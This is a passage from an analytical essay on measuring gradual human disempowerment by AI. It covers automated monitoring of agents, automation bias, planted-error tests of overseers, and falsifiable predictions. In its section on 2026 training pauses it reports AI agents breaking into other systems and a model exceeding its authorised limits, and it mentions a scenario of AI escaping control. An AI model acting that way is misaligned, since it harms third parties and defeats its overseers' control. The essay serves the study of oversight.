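An outside check has since supported the general direction. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI risks, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important work alone.

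METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. These answers deserve little weight. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

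This trend passes the timing test better than most, since AI that speeds up AI research would leave courts and parliaments less time to respond to each new system. It is weaker evidence about whether other institutions will stop needing people, because an AI company has unusually skilled staff, few outside rules on how it divides its work, and a product made for these tasks. A rise to 60% or 80% at level 4 would be compatible with the view that a few weak links will always need a person, but a rapid rise at level 5 would be harder to reconcile with it.

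Another figure from Anthropic measures agents' dependence on people more directly. Agents that employees direct spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If that share fell steadily without a drop in the quality of their work, the agents would be depending less on people. A single reading is hard to interpret because agents also wait while their users are away.

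### Decisions that nobody reviews

The share of decisions made without human review is, almost by definition, part of the mechanism of disempowerment. In his interview, republished by Homeland Security News Wire, Boudreaux also suggests tracking how much time people have to make decisions. Both measures are needed because a government could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every decision, even if an official who had to approve 2,000 in an eight-hour day had only about 14 seconds for each.

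Anthropic has published some of the few detailed numbers on agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human safety reviewer. The second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, so human reviewers saw roughly one in every one or two million.

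The true share without human review is much lower than this suggests, because the employees who direct the agents also read some of their output, though they can't read all of it. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of Anthropic's research on its own workforce, reports that in some teams, reading all the output of these sessions could take more than half the working week.

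People who review agents' actions approve most of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks its user before it runs commands or changes files, and the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Its earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Counting approvals alone would therefore suggest a loss of oversight, even though some of these users may have been supervising more sensibly.

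A count of decisions made without human review should weight them by their consequences. Spam filters have made billions of such decisions for years, and even someone who doubts that humanity is losing control would expect trivial decisions like these to multiply. The share of decisions that go unreviewed would be more informative if it covered only those that affect someone's income, liberty or health, and if the data also showed whether a person could later reopen the case.

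### Working without AI

An institution that can't work without AI can't credibly threaten to stop using it. Researchers have begun to measure loss of skill in individuals, and the best-known result comes from medicine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

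A fall of six percentage points in a few months is large, but the study was observational. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The result needs repeating elsewhere, preferably over years.

Randomised experiments on learning support part of the finding. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, and those without one scored 67%. The first group was not significantly faster at the tasks. This shows that AI can prevent people from gaining a skill, but not that people lose skills they already have.

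Whether people lose skills by relying on AI depends partly on the design of the tools that schools, companies and their suppliers choose. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse once they had to work alone. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers improved even more in practice, and afterwards did no worse than students who had practised without AI.

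An institution that stops hiring learners can lose ability even if no individual forgets anything. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. The company was growing quickly and changing its structure, so it doesn't claim that AI was the only cause. But a lasting fall like this across a profession would be an early sign of a shortage of people who can check the software.

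Sceptics also expect some skills to disappear, as mental arithmetic did when people bought calculators, so a better test would measure whether an institution can still do its job. An agency could switch off its AI one day a year and record how much of the normal work its staff complete. In an invented example, an office normally decides 2,000 claims a day. In the first year, its 40 caseworkers manage 1,800 without AI. Five years later, its ten remaining caseworkers manage 400. Output without AI has fallen from 90% of normal to 20%, but output per person has only fallen from 45 claims to 40. The office has mainly lost people rather than skill, and it could recover by hiring, unless other offices have also stopped training caseworkers.

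Such drills would pass all four tests if institutions repeated them. A sceptic would expect the results to level off at an acceptable minimum, because managers would notice the risk and keep enough staff. If the disempowerment argument is right, competition should keep pushing the results down.

### Overrides and planted errors

A fall in the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject, can mean either that people are losing control or that the AI is making fewer mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is wrong in 10% of cases and its overseers catch 80% of the mistakes, so they override it in 8% of cases. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases and the overseers stay equally alert, the rate falls to 1.6%. It also falls to 1.6% if the program doesn't improve but the overseers grow careless and catch only 16% of its mistakes.

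More overrides aren't always better either, since most of the judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse by overriding the algorithm.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes telling these cases apart by sending the overseers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. If 200 of the program's recommendations contain deliberate mistakes, overseers who object to 160 are paying attention, but overseers who object to only 32 are mostly approving whatever they see. The tester knows the right answers, so the result doesn't depend on the program's own error rate.

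Dratsch and colleagues in effect ran this test on radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

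These figures compare correct with incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The doctors were also working in an experiment, where mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, and an institution that hires fewer juniors today will have fewer experienced overseers later.

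Training in AI use doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All had completed a course on AI. Half, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This half scored about 73%, and the doctors who received advice without errors scored about 85%.

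Oversight may become harder as AI improves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who check a program that is nearly always right are also searching for something rare, so they may miss a larger share of its errors as it makes fewer of them.

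This suggests that planted errors could help overseers as well as test them, because overseers would see mistakes more often. Airports already do this with X-ray machines that sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a picture of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener whether she spotted it. An agency that did the same with benefit decisions would have to remove the false cases before they reached a claimant. It would also need to plant a fair number of errors, because with 200 of them and a detection rate of 40%, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way.

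The test has limits that planting more errors wouldn't fix. One reader of the essay commented that it would probably catch many failures of oversight, but mostly expected kinds that are easy to define. A tester can plant a wrong income in a benefit claim more easily than a subtly unfair rule. She also can't plant a mistake she wouldn't recognise herself, which matters more as AI takes on work that few people understand.

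The same reader pointed out that an institution may fail to act even when its overseers notice a problem, for example because it fears liability. Sandra Palmen would have passed a planted-error test, but her superiors at the Dutch tax authority ignored her memo. A complete test would therefore also record whether, after someone objected to a planted error, anyone with the power to change the decision did so, and how long it took.

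## What observations would count against the disempowerment argument?

Kulveit and colleagues name no result that would show they were wrong. They suggest many things to measure, including AI's share of the economy, the money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws (a rough guide to whether people can still understand them), but they leave the critical thresholds to later research. A measurement can count against their argument only if someone decides beforehand which results would do so.

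The table proposes observations that would count against the main causal claims. Its deadlines and grades are judgments. Most of the deadlines are levels of automation rather than years, because the argument is about what happens once AI can replace people in most of their work. If AI never becomes that capable, the argument will be irrelevant rather than false.

| Causal claim | Observation that would weaken it | When it should appear | Strength of the test |
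|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Democracies that live mainly on taxes from AI companies serve their citizens as well as before | Within ten years of such taxes supplying half of a state's revenue | Moderate, since the state would still need soldiers and officials |
| Competition forces institutions to replace people | Firms that keep people in charge of important decisions hold their market share without legal protection | Within ten years of AI matching their staff at those decisions | Strong, if it happens in several industries |
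| Firms that expect automation stop investing in human skills | Firms hire and train as many beginners as before in occupations that AI has nearly mastered | By about 2030 | Moderate |
| People lose influence when institutions need them less | Human influence over policy holds steady after AI does most paid work | Within twenty years of AI doing most paid work | Very strong |
| AI follows bad incentives more effectively than people do | People fare no worse where AI takes over work with a bad incentive, such as an insurer's review of claims | Within a few years, since insurers already use such systems | Moderate, and only for that incentive |
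| Trouble in one system spreads to the others | AI companies grow much richer while laws they oppose become stricter | By the time AI companies earn a tenth of national income | Moderate |
| The loss is permanent | People take back an institution that AI has run for years | Within twenty years of AI first running such institutions | Strong against permanence, weak against the other claims |

If people kept their influence over government after AI took over most paid work, that would come close to refuting the argument, because they would still have a say even though institutions no longer needed them. Researchers would have to look at cases where voters and powerful organisations want different things, because when the two agree, the outcome doesn't show who is in charge. As an invented example, suppose researchers ask voters about 200 proposed laws that would cost AI companies or the government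 money. Before automation, parliament passes 60% of the popular proposals and 20% of the unpopular ones. If the figures are much the same twenty years after AI took over most paid work, voters still have influence. If parliament passes 40% of each, public opinion no longer makes a difference, even if the country is rich and everyone votes.

Parliament could also pass this test because AI had changed what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them, so AI systems that wrote most of the news might shift public opinion toward their owners' interests. Researchers could check for this by giving a random group of citizens several days to question human witnesses about the same proposals, then comparing their views with everyone else's.

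Researchers can already run some of the weaker tests. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model did not favour disempowering answers. This is slight evidence against the claim about bad incentives, though it concerns only one company's assistant.

### Prosperity, calm and elections

Sceptics have long complained that no evidence could refute the case for catastrophic risk from AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, contrasts the investor Marc Andreessen, who makes this complaint, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which a very capable AI escapes by exploiting weaknesses in security systems and the people who run them. Defenders of gradual disempowerment can't reply this way, because their argument doesn't depend on a single critical moment.

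The complaint seems to fit gradual disempowerment especially well, since relative disempowerment is compatible with prosperity and elections. Kulveit and colleagues add that crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve. There may also be few protests, because a government with AI can predict unrest and stop it early. Prosperity, calm and regular elections therefore give a citizen no reason to think the argument is either right or wrong, because she would also expect them in a country that was managing AI well.

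Whether the complaint succeeds depends on how a defender states the argument. The weakest version is that AI could disempower humanity. No observation can refute this, since something that hasn't happened may still be possible. Disempowerment may be worth guarding against, but neither scandals nor years without them are much evidence about whether it is possible.

Another version of the argument, in which people might lose all their influence without any measurable sign, also fails. Influence is the ability to change what happens. If people have lost it, some vote, strike or lawsuit that would once have changed a decision no longer does, and researchers can look for that difference. Anyone who denies that there would be a difference needs to explain what people have lost.

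The disempowerment argument can be refuted when it is stated conditionally, for example as the claim that if AI does most paid work and a country takes no special precautions, its people will probably lose their influence over policy within twenty years. Prosperity and continued elections would be consistent with that claim, but voters repeatedly winning policy disputes with AI companies under those conditions would count against it. The claim that disempowerment is already well under way can also be refuted, and much sooner, using measures such as drills in which people work without AI.

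Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about a risk, and one good outcome can't refute a claim about risk, but several can. Suppose ten countries automate most of their work and all ten keep their influence for twenty years. If each had a 50% chance of losing it, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of this result would be about 0.1%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 35%. Ten successes would therefore nearly rule out the higher estimate but be consistent with the lower one. In practice, the countries would trade with each other and buy the same AI systems, so their outcomes wouldn't be independent and ten successes would be weaker evidence.

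If people keep their influence, a defender of the argument can also say that they did so because they heeded the warning. To test this, researchers would need to compare countries that took strong precautions with countries that didn't. If people kept as much influence in both groups, the precautions were unnecessary and the argument was wrong.

### Conflict and reversal

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out corrective feedback. He thinks people will react, possibly long before AI does most of their work. He attributes the omission to a kind of technological determinism, in which technology advances and society merely absorbs the effects.

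He first argues that people will respond to what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong, just as a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even when bad management was the real cause.

Beliefs like these can lead to organised conflict. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar conflict in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Writers Guild of America's demand for rules on AI during its 2023 strike. He imagines two opposing blocs, one of people whose living depends on AI companies and one of people who have lost work or autonomy to AI. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled,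 so they may organise better than earlier workers did.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese state can control deployment directly, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. He thinks these differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. They would also allow the comparison between countries needed to test the conditional version.

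Finally, a trend can reverse. Jedlička calls one such reversal a "social singularity", a point at which people react so strongly to the very advanced AI they expect that they redirect its development. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction could prevent the disempowerment.

Some of Jedlička's historical examples support the disempowerment argument. As he acknowledges, the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios needed writers to make films. Successful resistance has often relied on the power to withhold work, which people would lose in gradual disempowerment. His objection is therefore strongest for the years before AI can replace most workers.

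In their best reply, Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, culture and the state can each restrain the others, but argue that influence can also run in the opposite direction through the same connections. Their example is the tobacco companies, which spent decades using their wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

According to the disempowerment argument, fixing the problem in one part of society may also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People no longer depend on employers, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on taxes from their work. If voters ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, the state gains power over what they read. More direct democracy would give voters more power over the state, but it would also make the state more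 vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

The examples Kulveit and colleagues give are a good answer to the charge that they forgot about opposition, since each begins with people opposing something. But the examples don't show that opposition will fail. Many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and banned much of its advertising, and smoking fell. Kulveit and colleagues say only that such remedies can backfire.

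The result depends on whether people win back influence faster than they lose it. Suppose people have lost ten points on a hundred-point scale of influence. Each year, those who gained use their new power to take a further 10% of the total loss so far, while protests and new laws win back 15%. After twenty years, the loss shrinks to about 3.6 points. If protests and new laws win back only 5%, it grows to about 26.5. Nobody has estimated the real percentages. Jedlička says he offers no complete predictive model. He also warns against survivorship bias, because past societies' recoveries from technological trouble don't guarantee a recovery from AI that is cleverer than people. He accepts that governments could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

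### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society greatly. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely shown up in productivity figures, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in turning new AI methods into useful products and in getting those products widely used, with longer delays where mistakes are dangerous.

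They also predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers now supervise machines. They expect markets and regulators to punish companies that control their AI badly. Their example is driverless cars. The cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

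Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, offers some evidence against the second. In their experiments, AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test, because people often give to charity willingly. The prediction still stands partly because it is narrow, and an AI that could change voters' minds on questions where they had nothing to lose would still matter for collective control.

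In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so people have many chances to shape the result. They admit that this may seem "almost tautological" to readers who agree. They also say that a disappointing new model is no reason to adopt their view and a breakthrough is no reason to reject it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. Most news about AI therefore can't count against the view. They also call it a prescription as much as a prediction, so if people lost control of AI, they could reply that governments hadn't followed the advice. Similarly, if people kept control, a defender of the disempowerment argument could credit her own warning.

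If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly, and they think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. They are also building a system to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, but people still supervised it, so AI had not clearly learned to improve itself repeatedly.

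The AI Futures Project expects much faster change than *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. Its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects six of that paper's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning its goals with their own. The project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. If 2027 turns out to be an ordinary year, that scenario will have failed, but the argument for gradual disempowerment will not have, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability.

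Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see disputes about whether AI will transform society as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, more than factual ones about the technology. One underlying question they identify is how far ahead people should try to predict, which explains part of the disagreement here. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what would come after it, while Kulveit and colleagues worry most about the period when AI can do nearly everything.

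Even so, both sides agree that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not solve the problem, and that concentrated power is a serious danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept part of the claim about competition. They write that a person who had to approve every AI decision would either do so without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They recommend audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs instead.

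They differ over what happens to that supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to be paid for exercising it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, companies will hand most of the supervision to other AI systems. Researchers could track the share of working time people spend overseeing AI and plant errors to test whether they do it well. It would count heavily in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor if that share grew as AI took over other work, and overseers kept catching mistakes and getting them corrected. A share that grew at first and then shrank as AI improved would count against them.

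The driverless cars are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that companies can suffer for replacing people unsafely, but the winner in this market, Waymo, also replaced its drivers and did it well. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army that no longer needs soldiers is one of the most worrying possibilities in the disempowerment argument.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* relies heavily on governments. It argues for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and against sweeping restrictions on what companies may release. But it concedes that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have weakened the American government's ability to act. It found no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits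 and transparency rules. If this continues as AI improves, the prediction that people will stay in control may prove wrong, even if they could have done so.

### The pauses of 2026

Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist the pressure to hand work to AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. Several AI companies tested a related idea in 2026, when they held back despite strong competition.

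In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic launched a new model that same month.

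These decisions refute the extreme claim that no company in a race can ever stop. They are only weak evidence against the claim that resisters lose out eventually, because a pause of a few weeks is too short to show who loses. The companies also had commercial as well as safety reasons to pause, since their agents had broken into other people's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to fix such a fault. But fixing it would also make the agents better substitutes for human staff, so the pauses could even advance gradual disempowerment.

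Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the disempowerment argument better. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition weakened a safety commitment at a company that had made safety central to its reputation. But the change was to a written policy, and six months later the company paused some of its training. Many sceptics would also have expected a company to abandon an expensive promise, so they have little reason to change their minds.

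An agreement between rivals would be more informative. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If competitors kept a costly agreement for ten years, the claim about competition would be much weaker. It would be weaker still if they agreed to limit AI that worked perfectly, in order to keep people in important jobs.

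### Why stability so far is weak evidence

The economic figures for early 2026 are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Thompson (2026), who asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts their view of the labour market so far.

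A fairly normal labour market is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but Kulveit and colleagues made no such prediction. Institutions still needed people for most work in 2026, so both believers in the disempowerment argument and sceptics should have expected a fairly normal labour market and working elections.

Steady human influence would be much stronger evidence against the argument once AI does most paid work, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reader gives the argument a 20% chance of being right. She thinks that, while people still do most paid work, their influence has a 95% chance of holding steady if the argument is right and a 98% chance if it is wrong. Seeing it hold steady lowers her estimate only to about 19.5%. Once AI does most paid work, she thinks people's influence has a 10% chance of holding steady for twenty years if the argument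 is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Seeing it hold steady for that long would lower an estimate of 20% to about 3%.

Collecting more early evidence can't make up for its weakness. Before AI can replace most workers, ten years without signs of disempowerment don't count as ten independent tests of the argument. Institutions still need people in all of those years, which would explain the lack of signs whether or not the argument is right.

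Part of the argument can be tested sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make them worthless. This should begin before AI can do the work. If accountants, programmers and radiologists keep training as many successors as before while AI approaches their level, that part of the argument will look weak by about 2030. If training collapses before AI can do the work, institutions could come to depend on AI that isn't yet good enough to replace the people they have lost.
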